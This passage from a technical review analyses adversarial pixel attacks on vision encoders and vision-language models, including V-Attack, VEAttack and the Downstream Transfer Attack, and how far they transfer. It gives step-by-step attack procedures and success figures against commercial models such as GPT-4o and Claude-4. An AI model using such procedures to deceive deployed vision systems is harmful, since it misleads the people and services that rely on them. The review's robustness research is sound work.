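Zini and colleagues attribute the low success rates of their targeted attacks partly to the large difference in meaning between random source and target images. But in Jia and colleagues' attacks on closed models, the average CLIP similarity between source and target images was nearly the same for successful attacks (0.475) as for failed ones (0.466), so the difference in meaning had little to do with which random pairs succeeded. The comparison included few closely related pairs, so a similar target might still be much easier to reach.

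### Patch tokens mix in the rest of the image

FOA-Attack is designed to replace the whole scene. An attacker may instead want to change a single object, so that a model describes a dog on a sofa as a cat but still identifies the sofa correctly. *V-Attack* argues that patch tokens are a poor target for this kind of attack because self-attention has mixed information from the whole image into each of them. The attack changes the value vectors in the encoder's last layer instead.

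The researchers examined both kinds of vector in CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder LLaVA-1.5 uses. They projected the patch tokens and the class token into the space that CLIP's images and texts share, and averaged each dimension, or channel, over the patches. A few channels dominated the average patch token and also stood out in the class token, which suggests that they hold information about the whole image. These channels were strongest in high-norm patch tokens. The value vectors were spread much more evenly over the channels.

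The second piece of evidence is the entropy of the numbers in each layer:

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log(Nd)}\sum_{i,j}p_{ij}\log p_{ij}$$

Here $N$ is the number of patches, $d$ is the number of channels, and $p_{ij}$ comes from a softmax over all the entries. Entropy is high when the entries are about equal and low when a few are much larger than the rest. The entropy of the patch tokens drops sharply in the middle layers, while that of the value vectors stays high. The researchers conclude that the value vectors retain richer local information.

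This is weak evidence, because this kind of entropy measures only how even the numbers are. Two entries of 0 and 1 have an entropy of 0.84. Multiplying both by ten reduces the entropy to less than 0.001 without changing the information. A few very large channels are enough to cause the drop, so the entropy result mostly repeats the channel result.

In a more direct comparison with text, the researchers measured how similar each patch's vectors were to the words "dog" and "horse". The highest similarity to "dog" was 0.28 for the value vectors and 0.22 for the patch tokens, and for "horse" it was 0.33 and 0.25. The value vectors also showed each animal's region clearly, while the patch tokens gave a scattered pattern.

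CLIP's training may also explain this difference. In the last layer, the value vectors affect CLIP's loss through the class token, but the patch outputs don't affect it, so training aligns only the values with text.

The last layer computes its attention values from the previous layer's patch tokens using only a normalisation and a linear map, so the values cannot contain any information about the image that those tokens lack. The earlier tokens, which LLaVA uses, would be a fairer comparison than the last layer's outputs.

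### V-Attack step by step

The attacker supplies a source word, such as "dog", and a target word, such as "cat". No target image is necessary. Each step of the attack then works as follows:

1. Crop the current image at random, keeping at least 75% of it, and resize the result.
2. Run it through each source encoder and extract the value vectors of the patches in the last layer.
3. Apply self-attention to these vectors, using them as queries, keys and values at once. Patches with similar values reinforce one another. Call the results $\tilde v_i$.
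4. Compute the cosine similarity $s$ between each $\tilde v_i$ and the source word, and select the patches above the midpoint between the highest and lowest similarity. If the similarities run from 0.04 to 0.28, the threshold is 0.16.
5. Move the pixels to make the selected patches more similar to the target word and less similar to the source word, then clip the change to the budget.

The quantity that the attack raises is

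$$L=\sum_{k}\sum_{i\in I_k}\Big[s(\tilde v_i^{(k)},t_{\text{target}})-s(\tilde v_i^{(k)},t_{\text{source}})\Big]$$

where $I_k$ is the set of selected patches in source encoder $k$. The threshold in step 4 is relative, so the attack always selects some patches, even after it has removed most traces of the dog.

The main test used 300 COCO photographs, a budget of 16/255 and 200 steps. GPT-4o chose a prominent object in each photograph and a replacement from the same broad category, such as apples for bananas, which is a smaller change than most of Zini and colleagues' random pairs require. The table gives the average score for captions, followed by the score for questions about the object:

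| Model | M-Attack | V-Attack, three source encoders | V-Attack, CLIP ViT-L/14 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.370 / 0.363 | 0.504 / 0.453 | 0.554 / 0.542 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.405 / 0.409 | 0.536 / 0.555 | 0.283 / 0.352 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.483 / 0.398 | 0.560 / 0.636 | 0.210 / 0.240 |
| GPT-4o | 0.544 / 0.475 | 0.668 / 0.597 | 0.445 / 0.391 |

V-Attack with three source encoders beats M-Attack on every model and both tasks. The single-encoder version does best on LLaVA because it attacks LLaVA's own encoder. The paper's headline improvement of 36% matches the average improvement on questions (0.560 against 0.411). The average improvement on captions is 26% (0.567 against 0.450).

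The paper's "success rates" are average scores, not the share of images that the model misread as intended. An answer scores 1 if it names the target object but not the original, 0 if it names the original but not the target, and 0.5 if it names both or neither. An attack that only made the object unrecognisable could therefore score 0.5 on every image. If no caption under V-Attack named the original object, only 13% of the captions would need to name the target to produce an average of 0.567. The true share is probably higher, since some captions must still have named the original, but it can't be calculated from the published averages.

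V-Attack also affects later commercial models, though the same caution applies. Its caption scores were 0.534 on GPT-5, 0.589 on GPT-o3, 0.453 on Gemini-2.5 and 0.263 on Claude-4.

### Which parts of V-Attack matter

Selecting the right patches makes a large difference. On DeepSeek-VL, the question score fell from 0.636 to 0.463 when the attack changed all the patches instead of only the selected ones. Removing the self-attention in step 3 lowered the question score to 0.521 but barely changed the caption score.

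The researchers also built two attacks on patch tokens that use the same source encoders and random crops. In a captioning test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Patch-Attack, which changes all the patch tokens, scored 0.388 on LLaVA, 0.325 on InternVL and 0.349 on DeepSeek-VL, while V-Attack scored 0.471, 0.424 and 0.421. This comparison does not isolate the effect of targeting value vectors, because Patch-Attack also lacks the selection step.

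X-Attack is the better control because it selects patches by their similarity to the source word, as V-Attack does. V-Attack beat it on every model and both tasks. Value vectors are therefore a better target than the last layer's patch outputs when the attacker uses text to guide the attack. The experiment does not show whether this is because value vectors mix in less of the rest of the image or because CLIP's training aligned them with text.

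Extending the single-encoder attack to the values of the last four layers improved every score. The caption score rose from 0.554 to 0.640 on LLaVA and from 0.283 to 0.465 on InternVL. Kim and colleagues' universal attack on values worked best in the middle layers, but it only had to disrupt the values. V-Attack has to compare values with words, and the values that allow this are most likely to be near the end of the encoder, where CLIP matches images with text.

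## From the encoder to the task: how far the damage carries

An attack on the encoder doesn't target a particular task, so one altered image should cause errors in every task that uses the encoder's output. The supplement to *PA-Attack* shows single images tested on three tasks with LLaVA-1.5-7B. After PA-Attack altered a photograph of a plane, the model's caption described a clock on a table, and the model answered "No" when asked whether the picture contained a plane. When AttackVLM-ii or M-Attack altered the photograph instead, the caption still mentioned a plane, and the model still answered "Yes".

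The third task was an open question, "What is under the plane?" After PA-Attack, the model replied that a clock was under the plane. It had denied that there was a plane when asked directly, but this question mentioned one.

### Attacks built for one task

To find out how well images built for one task work on others, Mei and colleagues ran the white-box attack APGD on LLaVA-1.5-7B at 4/255, using COCO captions, VQAv2 or OK-VQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge. Lower scores mean a stronger attack:

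| Attack | COCO captions (CIDEr) | VQAv2 (accuracy) | OK-VQA (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 74.5 | 58.9 |
| APGD built on COCO captions | 13.1 | 45.9 | 25.7 |
| APGD built on VQAv2 | 58.5 | 25.3 | 41.7 |
| APGD built on OK-VQA | 43.8 | 53.3 | 14.6 |
| VEAttack | 7.1 | 38.4 | 21.9 |

APGD attacks built on VQAv2 leave about half of the caption score, while VEAttack leaves 6%. On each question set, however, APGD attacks built for that set are clearly stronger than VEAttack. An attacker who knows the task and has access to the whole model would therefore do better with APGD attacks built for that task, at least for question answering.

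The caption attack transfers to other tasks better than either question attack. It lowers VQAv2 accuracy by 38% and OK-VQA accuracy by 56%, whereas the two question attacks each lower accuracy on the other's task by less than 30%. Similarity between tasks evidently doesn't guarantee transfer. The caption attack probably transfers better because a caption mentions several things in the picture, so the attack has to disturb more of the image's content than an attack on one short answer, which can succeed by changing only the content relevant to that answer.

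Even the caption attack tends to leave part of the original caption intact. In Mei and colleagues' examples, captions after APGD were wrong but kept phrases such as "in the water" or "running". After VEAttack, captions of the same photographs described food or a game controller. But VEAttack leads the caption attack by only 3.8 points on OK-VQA, which could be due to chance with 500 samples.

Pulfer and colleagues found a similar pattern on DINOv2 ViT-S. An attack built on the segmentation loss left classification accuracy at 40.6%, while attacking the patch tokens reduced it to almost zero. An attack built on the classification loss transferred better, lowering the segmentation score from 81.4 to 19.8. In several of their examples, the predicted outlines barely changed, but the regions inside them received the wrong label. The segmentation score counts a bus labelled as a train as an error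 even if its outline is accurate, so the score falls sharply even when the encoder preserves information about shape.

### Retrieval, matching and grounding

Some systems compare the encoder's features directly, with no language model to fill in what is missing. In image retrieval, for example, a system ranks stored photographs by how similar their features are to those of a query. Pulfer and colleagues tested this with DINOv2 on photographs of Oxford buildings, at the same average distortion of 40 decibels. They measured mean average precision, which is high when the correct photographs are near the top of the ranking:

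| Encoder | Easy, clean | Easy, attacked | Hard, clean | Hard, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 82.1 | 0.6 | 41.4 | 0.5 |
| ViT-B | 85.7 | 1.6 | 49.4 | 0.8 |
| ViT-L | 87.9 | 1.0 | 53.1 | 1.3 |
| ViT-G | 85.2 | 7.4 | 52.3 | 4.2 |

The largest encoder, ViT-G, withstands the attack slightly better than the others, but it too becomes useless for retrieval.

CLIP's zero-shot classifier also compares features directly. In Pulfer and colleagues' test on ImageNetV2, a newer test set for ImageNet's classes, the attack reduced its accuracy from 55.95% to 0.03%, below the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. A result below chance makes sense because the attack turns the features away from their clean direction, which makes the correct class less likely to be chosen than most others.

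VEAttack does similar damage when CLIP matches photographs with captions. In Mei and colleagues' test on Flickr30k, the correct photograph was missing from the top ten results for 98.5% of the captions. If the test used the usual 1,000 photographs, that is close to the 99% expected from a random ranking.

The attacks did less damage to visual grounding, the task of finding the object that a phrase describes. Mei and colleagues attacked ReCLIP, a grounding system that uses CLIP to choose among candidate boxes, at 2/255. Its accuracy, averaged over six test sets, fell from 49.7% to 27.3% under VEAttack and to 29.3% under the class-token attack AttackVLM-ii. VEAttack's advantage was small, and AttackVLM-ii was stronger on one of the six sets.

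The drop may be smaller because a system that chooses from a few boxes will sometimes be right by chance. ReCLIP also runs CLIP on crops of the image, and pixel changes designed for the whole image may work less well on a resized crop. The result doesn't mean that spatial tasks are generally harder to attack, since Silva and colleagues' attention loss was most effective on captioning, segmentation and depth estimation. In one example from Pulfer and colleagues, attacking the patch tokens of Segment Anything, a model that outlines the object a user clicks on, changed the outline for the same click.

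### Why question answering falls less than captioning

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, VEAttack at 4/255 lowers the COCO caption score by 94% but VQAv2 accuracy by only 48%. Mei and colleagues suspected that the language model relies less on the image when it answers a question. To check, they measured how much attention the model's output tokens pay to different parts of the input in the first, middle and last layers:

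| Task | Attention to image tokens | Attention to instruction tokens |
|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| VQAv2 | 0.08 | 0.47 |

These numbers are presumably each group's total share of the attention. If each of LLaVA's 576 image tokens received 0.10, their total would be far above one, which is impossible.

As expected, the image's share of attention is lower for questions than for captions, but only by a fifth, whereas the score falls about half as much for questions. A question also contains more specific information than a request for a caption, so it may attract more attention without making the image less important.

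VT-Attack's results are harder to reconcile with this explanation. At 4/255, it lowers the same model's VQAv2 accuracy far more than VEAttack does, and even more than an APGD attack built for that task, although it is weaker than VEAttack on captions. If low attention to the image protected VQAv2 accuracy from VEAttack, it should also have limited the damage from VT-Attack.

Another explanation is that a language model can answer some questions without using the image. After PA-Attack, for example, the model still called a zebra "black and white". The researchers attribute such failures of the attack to strong associations in the language model, which can override the altered patch tokens.

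Tests without images show how common such answers can be. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models including LLaVA-1.5 scored 49–60% on questions with answer options when given only the text, and 57–94% when given the image as well. LLaVA-1.5 may depend on the image less than some other models. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) reports that for 25.3% of the samples in the MMVP test, blurring the whole image lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30%.

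The benefit of seeing the image varies widely between tests. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that the image raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on a set of medical questions and by 77.3 points on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents. At least one of the five models tested answered 46% of the questions correctly without the image. Almost half of the questions were multiple-choice, however, so some of these answers were probably lucky guesses. On the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), by contrast, models without the image scored 1–9%.

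VEAttack's results fit this explanation fairly well. It lowers LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy by 48% on VQAv2, 63% on OK-VQA and 73% on TextVQA. TextVQA questions are about text in the picture, which a model can seldom guess, whereas many VQAv2 questions are yes-or-no and much easier to guess.

Mei and colleagues do not report LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on VQAv2 with no image, which would be the decisive comparison. An attack could push accuracy even below that score, because an attacked image gives the model false information rather than none, and this can replace a correct guess with a wrong answer.

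### The effect of the scoring scale

Some of the gap between the tasks comes from how researchers score them. Pulfer and colleagues attacked PaliGemma's encoder at three levels of distortion and reported results for each type of question in VQAv2. A lower number of decibels means a larger change to the image:

| Distortion | Captions, CIDEr | Captions, ROUGE-L | Yes/no questions | Number questions | Other questions |
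|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 131.4 | 59.0 | 95.9 | 72.5 | 76.9 |
| 45 dB | 33.0 | 32.2 | 83.4 | 50.6 | 53.4 |
| 40 dB | 16.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 | 38.7 | 41.6 |
| 35 dB | 3.6 | 22.3 | 67.5 | 25.6 | 28.5 |

At 40 decibels, accuracy falls by 21% on yes-or-no questions and by about 46% on the other two types. Pulfer and colleagues point out the larger drop for the less trivial "other" questions. But a model that guesses "yes" or "no" is right about half the time, so only the part of the score above 50 reflects what it gets from the image. On that basis, the loss is

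$$\frac{95.9-76.0}{95.9-50}\approx 43\%$$

which is close to the losses on number questions (47%) and other questions (46%). The same correction gives 62% at 35 decibels, compared with 65% and 63%. Yes-or-no questions therefore seem to be about as vulnerable as the others, with a score that hides the damage.

The choice of caption score matters just as much. A caption of the wrong scene scores almost nothing on CIDEr but still earns some points on ROUGE-L for ordinary phrases. At 40 decibels, PaliGemma's CIDEr score falls by 88% but its ROUGE-L score by only 54%. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, VEAttack lowers ROUGE-L by 46%, slightly less than it lowers VQAv2 accuracy. Captions contain more errors after an attack, but the difference between 94% and 48% greatly exaggerates how much more the encoder attack harms captioning than question answering.

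### Adding the language model to the attack

Changes in the patch tokens reach the later layers of the language model. Mei and colleagues plotted the hidden states of LLaVA's first visual token across layers and found them more scattered for an attacked image than for a clean one. They used t-SNE, which compresses long vectors into two dimensions and can distort the distances between them, so the plot shows the size of the change only roughly.

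Mei and colleagues' combined attack, whose loss includes these hidden states, took 278% longer than VEAttack on Flickr30k. Its results were mixed at both 2/255 and 4/255. At 2/255, its caption score was slightly lower than VEAttack's on Flickr30k (10.1 against 10.7) but higher on COCO (12.3 against 10.8).

Mei and colleagues conclude that the language model adds little and that attacking the encoder is enough. This is reasonable for captions, but VEAttack had already brought caption scores so low that no attack could have reduced them much further. VQAv2 would have been a more informative test, since APGD lowers accuracy there by 13 points more than VEAttack does. APGD's gradient also comes from the model's answer, while the combined attack only rewards changes in the hidden states, whether or not they lead to a wrong answer. Access to the language model may therefore help an attacker more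 than this experiment suggests.

### Does the decoder decide the outcome?

*Corrupted but Correct* (Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attack changes the encoder's output by a similar amount for every image, and that the language model, or decoder, then amplifies the change for some images and suppresses it for others. If so, robustness would depend mainly on the decoder, and protecting the encoder alone would probably not be enough.

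They attacked 200 COCO photographs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 16/255, trying to make the model produce the caption "A coconut." The attack had two stages of 500 steps:

1. Change the pixels to pull the encoder's representation towards the target, without any text prompt.
2. Continue with the whole model and the target caption. This stage uses teacher forcing, which means that the model receives the correct earlier words of the caption and the loss depends on the probability of each next word.

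The model then described each image freely. To follow the attack through the model, Arokiaraj and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the language model's final output step to an intermediate vector. This ranks all 152,064 tokens in the vocabulary, with the most likely first. A negative shift means that "coconut" moved closer to the top than it was for the clean image:

| Group | Encoder-stage loss | "Coconut" in the description | Images | Shift at the projector output | Shift at the last layer |
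|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | Below 0.5 | Yes | 38 | −5,724 | −3,754 |
| Gap | Below 0.5 | No | 9 | −2,274 | −3,232 |
| Resistant | 0.5 or more | Not part of the definition | 153 | −3,619 | +1,580 |

The shifts for the resistant group come from a random sample of 50 images. In this group, the attack at first moves "coconut" towards the top, but the direction reverses around layers 15 to 18 of the 28-layer decoder. Arokiaraj and colleagues interpret this as the language model actively suppressing "coconut" based on its priors about ordinary images.

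The definitions of the groups suggest instead that most of the resistance was in the encoder. An image counts as resistant if the attack on the encoder did not reach the threshold, before the decoder played any part. Of the 47 images on which the attack did reach the threshold, 38 (81%) led the model to write the target word.

The shifts don't support the claim of amplification either. At the projector output, the susceptible group's shift is 58% larger than the resistant group's, so the two are not very similar. The susceptible group's shift then shrinks in the decoder, from −5,724 to −3,754. Only the gap group's shift grows, and it ends close to the susceptible group's, although no image in the gap group made the model write "coconut".

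The reversal in the resistant group is still unexplained. The decoder may suppress the target, or the first stage may have produced a weaker or different change in these images, which the decoder then processed normally. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. Arokiaraj and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and say they could not carry out the intervention that would have tested the cause.

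They also trained a simple classifier to tell susceptible from resistant images using only the projector output. Its AUC was 0.858, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.630 on the clean versions of the same images. This suggests that the two groups differ before they reach the decoder. The researchers warn that the test is partly circular, because the loss that defines the groups comes from the same representation.

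### A rank that never changes

Arokiaraj and colleagues' most striking result is that, given the first word of the target caption, "A", the second word, "coconut", ranked exactly 3,488 for all 200 images, both clean and attacked. They call this an "architectural constant" and treat it as the exact point where the attack fails.

More likely, this measurement did not depend on the image. The rank of one word among 152,064 depends on small differences in probability, so photographs of a truck and a bird should not give exactly the same rank. An error that kept the image out of this part of the calculation would make the rank constant. The probability of the first word, "A", did change under attack, so any such error would have to affect only the second step.

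The constant also conflicts with the paper's starting point, that the attack can bring the teacher-forced loss close to zero. A word at rank 3,488 has at least 3,487 others that are as likely or more likely, so its probability is at most 1/3,488. Its contribution to the usual cross-entropy loss is then at least

$$\ln 3{,}488 \approx 8.2$$

A loss of 8.2 on the second token makes the average over the caption's three tokens at least 2.7, even if the model predicts the other two with certainty. The reported loss is near zero, so averaging cannot have hidden the failure on the second token, contrary to what Arokiaraj and colleagues suggest. Either the rank or the reported loss must come from a different calculation.

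### One target word and one model

A model that doesn't write "coconut" may still describe the image wrongly. If it called a truck a boat, it would still count as resistant in this experiment as long as its encoder-stage loss was high enough. The 38 successes amount to 19% of the images. Zini and colleagues found similarly low rates for targeted attacks on the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, although untargeted attacks on that model nearly always succeeded.

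The 7-billion-parameter model is also vulnerable to untargeted attacks. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) attacked it with full access and budgets of 0.002 to 0.005 of the pixel range, or about 0.5 to 1.3 levels out of 255. In one example at 0.003, the model's answer about a coastal scene became meaningless.

The SSGRA attack pushes the vectors inside the model towards directions that the next linear layer almost erases. Suppose a layer multiplies the first coordinate of a vector by 2 and the second by 0.001. It turns (3, 1) into (6, 0.001), but if an attack changes the vector to (0.1, 3), the output is only (0.2, 0.003), and most of the information is lost. Among the three models tested, SSGRA's lead over other attacks was largest on Qwen2.5-VL. The decoder therefore does not reliably protect this model. However,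 SSGRA uses the decoder's gradients, and an attack on the encoder alone might do less damage.

Arokiaraj and colleagues also tried to predict from the pixels which images the attack would affect. A measure of object texture that works for convolutional networks had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the encoder-stage loss. Images with more fine detail were slightly easier to attack (correlation −0.30). Between half and two-thirds of the trucks and trains were susceptible, compared with none of the birds or beds, but there were only a few images of each because the 200 photographs were spread over COCO's 80 categories.

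The zebra example shows that the decoder has some influence, but there are better ways to measure it. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) used questions where the image supports a different answer from the one the language model would probably give without it. When a LLaVA model had answered according to the image, replacing its internal state at the answer position with the state from a run without the image reversed 70–83% of the answers, depending on the model. Researchers could apply the same intervention to attacked images, substituting states from clean runs at the projector output and then at successive decoder layers, to find where an attack succeeds or fails.

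## Transfer to other encoders and fine-tuned copies

An attacker often can't be sure which encoder a system uses or whether its developer has changed the encoder's weights. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounding-Driven Attack* that an attack transfers to another vision-language model only if the pixel changes alter the features of the target's encoder and the altered features change the model's answer. Whether the features change depends mainly on the target's encoder, which may be identical to the one used to create the attack, a fine-tuned copy of it or a different network.

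### The same encoder in another system

An attack on an encoder is a direct attack on every system that shares it. In the main test by Mei and colleagues, VEAttack on CLIP ViT-L/14 reduced the COCO caption scores of the two LLaVA-1.5 models and OpenFlamingo-9B to nearly zero, although the three have different language models.

However, the encoders may have to match exactly. Zhang and colleagues also built attacks on CLIP ViT-L/14 and tried them on LLaVA-1.5-7B, at 8/255. VT-Attack produced a wrong caption for only 46.0% of the photographs. One possible reason is that the source was CLIP's 224-pixel version, whose weights differ from those of the 336-pixel version in LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA would then also have had to resize the altered image. The language model that judged the captions may also have applied a strict standard for counting a caption as wrong.

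An attack can fail even against an encoder with identical weights if the system changes the image first. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, applied strong random transformations to attacked images before encoding them. This raised the performance of ordinary models from near zero to about the level of models with adversarially trained encoders. The attacker in this test knew all the weights but not the transformations.

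### Fine-tuning as a defence

Developers often fine-tune a public encoder by continuing its training on their own data. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA takes fewer resources because it keeps the original weights and trains only a small correction to some of them. Pulfer and colleagues used LoRA with rank 8 on the query and value matrices. In a Base-size encoder, each of these matrices has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries. Its correction is the product of two thin matrices with 12,288 entries in total, about 2% as many.

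They fine-tuned three encoders to classify ImageNet photographs and then attacked the original public encoders at 40 decibels. The table shows the accuracy of each version on the altered images, in percent. The task-specific attack uses the loss of a classifier trained on the original encoder:

| Encoder | Attack | Original encoder | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Task-agnostic | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
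| MAE | Task-agnostic | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN | Task-agnostic | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |
| DINOv2 | Task-specific | 4.4 | 5.0 | 92.0 |
| MAE | Task-specific | 5.9 | 6.1 | 77.1 |
| MSN | Task-specific | 5.1 | 6.0 | 75.7 |

Fine-tuning with LoRA gives almost no protection, but full fine-tuning seems to give a great deal. The fully fine-tuned DINOv2 classifies 92.4% of the altered images correctly, slightly more than the original encoder's 90.5% on clean images. Pulfer and colleagues do not report the fine-tuned copies' accuracy on clean images, so we don't know how much accuracy the attack still removes, but for DINOv2 it is at most 7.6 points.

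### The Downstream Transfer Attack

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their attack also uses only the public encoder, but it made fully fine-tuned copies fail on most images. Like the basic attack, it lowers $S_k$, the average cosine similarity between clean and attacked tokens after layer $k$. The researchers prefer this average to a single cosine over all the tokens joined together, arguing that cosine similarities between such long vectors (151,296 numbers) all tend towards the same value. In their ablation, though, the average was only slightly better in most cases.

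The more important idea is to use $S_k$ to choose the layer. On copies fine-tuned for CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded more often when it had reached a lower $S_k$ on the public encoder, whichever layer it targeted. An attacker can therefore compare layers without any access to the copy. For an encoder with 12 layers, the procedure is as follows:

1. Add random noise within the budget, then attack layer 1 for three steps.
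2. If $S_1$ falls below 0.25, stop and use this image.
3. Otherwise start again and attack layers 4 to 12 together for 20 steps.
4. Pick the four layers with the lowest similarity.
5. Start once more and attack only those four.

Step 3 saves time because attacking the layers together ranks them in much the same order as attacking each separately. The best layers depended on the pre-training. They were layers 1 to 3 for MAE, 7 to 9 for DINO, and 11 and 12 for AugReg, an encoder trained on labelled images.

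Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Base-size versions of these encoders on ten datasets and attacked them with a budget of 10/255. They report an average success rate of 93.1% on the fully fine-tuned copies. This rate is the share of all test images that the model gets wrong, so it includes images that the model already got wrong before the attack. On the dataset of aircraft types, for instance, the fully fine-tuned MAE has a clean accuracy of only 48.2%. Converting the rates to accuracies avoids the problem. The following table gives averages over the ten datasets, in percent. AdaptFormer, like LoRA, freezes the original weights, but it adds small networks alongside the existing layers:

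| Pre-training | Full fine-tuning, no attack | Full fine-tuning, attacked | LoRA, attacked | AdaptFormer, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | 86.6 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| MAE | 82.4 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| DINO | 88.3 | 11.9 | 5.7 | 4.1 |

The attack removes most of the accuracy even after this correction. Full fine-tuning noticeably reduces the damage only for DINO, and much of that reduction comes from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. On SVHN, accuracy under attack is 62.9% after full fine-tuning, 22.0% after LoRA and 9.7% after AdaptFormer. House numbers look unlike most ImageNet photographs, so full fine-tuning may have had to change the encoder more.

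The damage also carries over to copies fine-tuned for other tasks. For a segmentation model built on MAE, the average overlap score fell from 48.1 to 15.5. An object detector's score fell less, from 51.5 to 35.6, but in that test the attack altered only a 448 × 448 pixel region in the upper left corner.

### Why the two results differ

Both studies tested MAE, but after full fine-tuning it kept 87.3% accuracy in one and 5.2% in the other, so the choice of encoder can't explain their conflicting results.

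The most obvious difference is the size of the pixel changes. At 40 decibels, the root-mean-square change is about 2.5 levels. The Downstream Transfer Attack's budget of 10/255 allows changes of up to 10 levels, or about 28 decibels. The attack on layer 1 takes steps of almost 13 levels, more than the budget, so many pixel values probably end at their limit. The changes may therefore be nearly four times as large as those at 40 decibels.

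The choice of layer also matters. Pulfer and colleagues normally attack the encoder's final output, while the Downstream Transfer Attack can stop at layer 1. Zheng and colleagues ran NRDM, an older attack, as a baseline on layer 8 with the same 10/255 budget, and the fully fine-tuned MAE kept 66.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The Downstream Transfer Attack reduced accuracy to 10.1%, about what guessing would give, and PAP, another baseline that targets early layers, reduced it to 10.0%. These attacks also use different losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the layer, but PAP beat NRDM even though PAP adds one fixed pattern to every image and NRDM designs a perturbation for each one.

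This may be because early layers detect simple features such as edges, which remain useful for a new task, so fine-tuning may change them little. If an attack corrupts the output of layer 1, the corruption reaches every later layer, however much fine-tuning has changed their weights. An attack on the last layer depends on how all 12 layers act together, and fine-tuning can alter any of them. But early layers are not always the best target, since PAP did little damage to fully fine-tuned copies of DINO and AugReg.

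The ImageNet copies may also have changed more during fine-tuning, because ImageNet is much larger than CIFAR-10 and most of the other nine datasets. Neither team reports how much the weights changed, but Zheng and colleagues compared layer-8 tokens from the original and the fine-tuned copy and found them more similar on altered images than on clean ones. They take this as a sign that the copy inherits the original's weaknesses.

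Running both attacks at both budgets on the same fine-tuned encoders would settle most of this. Until then, the safer conclusion is that full fine-tuning protects against small changes aimed at the final features, but a developer shouldn't rely on it against larger changes aimed at a well-chosen layer.

### Transfer between different encoders

Pulfer and colleagues built attacks on each of 18 public encoders and tried them on all the others, at 40 decibels. They scored each attack by relative efficiency, which compares its damage with that of an attack that uses the target task's own loss:

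$$\eta = 100\times\frac{\text{score under this attack}-\text{clean score}}{\text{score under task-specific attack}-\text{clean score}}$$

Attacks rarely transferred strongly between encoders. Strong transfer was more likely between different sizes of encoder with the same pre-training method, but it was not reliable even then. DINO and MSN were the easiest targets. The researchers found no clear pattern to explain which pairs of encoders showed strong transfer.

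Larger changes and better optimisation helped a great deal. At 32 decibels, a root-mean-square change of about 6.4 levels, they attacked the features of iBOT, another encoder trained without labels. The table shows classification accuracy on the source and on three other Base-size encoders. MI-FGSM adds momentum to the gradient steps, and SIA applies random transformations to parts of the image while it computes the gradient:

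| Method | iBOT (source) | MSN | MAE | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 85.8 | 71.5 | 90.5 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 75.1 | 49.5 | 85.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 5.1 | 50.5 | 38.3 | 80.0 |
| SIA | 0.5 | 17.9 | 13.5 | 39.2 |

PGD is the strongest method on the source encoder, iBOT, and the weakest on every other encoder, probably because it exploits details that only iBOT has. DINOv2 is the most resistant even though its training uses iBOT's loss for masked patches, so similar training doesn't guarantee transfer.

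DINOv2 was also a difficult target in *Backbone is All You Need* (2026), which attacked synthetic-image detectors built on frozen encoders. Attacks between CLIP and Swin, another type of vision transformer, succeeded about 56% of the time, but attacks transferred to DINOv2 succeeded only 8–10% of the time. Attacks built on DINOv2 transferred better to the other encoders. The paper suggests that registers, the extra storage tokens, make DINOv2 harder to attack. That can't be the whole explanation, because direct attacks on DINOv2 work very well.

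There is less evidence on newer encoders. *Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that a visible adversarial patch lowered the accuracy of a DINOv3-based classifier from 94.2% to 32.8%. The paper describes this as transfer from convolutional networks, but it lists a separate number of training steps for each target. This suggests that the same method was used to train a new patch for each model, not that one altered image fooled both.

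### VEAttack between vision-language models

Mei and colleagues tested transfer in both directions between vision-language models with different encoders. The table gives CIDEr scores for captions, with the source encoders in the rows and the models under attack in the columns:

| Source encoder | LLaVA-1.5-7B | OpenFlamingo-9B | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 79.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
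| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| mPLUG-Owl2's encoder | 114.5 | 84.5 | 9.1 | 131.8 |
| Qwen-VL's encoder | 119.4 | 86.0 | 128.3 | 19.3 |

The attacks used a budget of 16/255, except those from CLIP on LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which used 8/255. An attack on Qwen-VL's encoder nearly destroys Qwen-VL's captions but has no measurable effect on LLaVA. LLaVA's score under this attack, 119.4, is higher than its clean score, but the clean score comes from a different set of images, so the difference doesn't mean that the attack improved the captions.

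Attacks crafted on CLIP transferred better to one other target, MiniGPT-4, lowering its score from 96.7 to 55.2. Attacks crafted on an adversarially trained version of CLIP transfer much better still.

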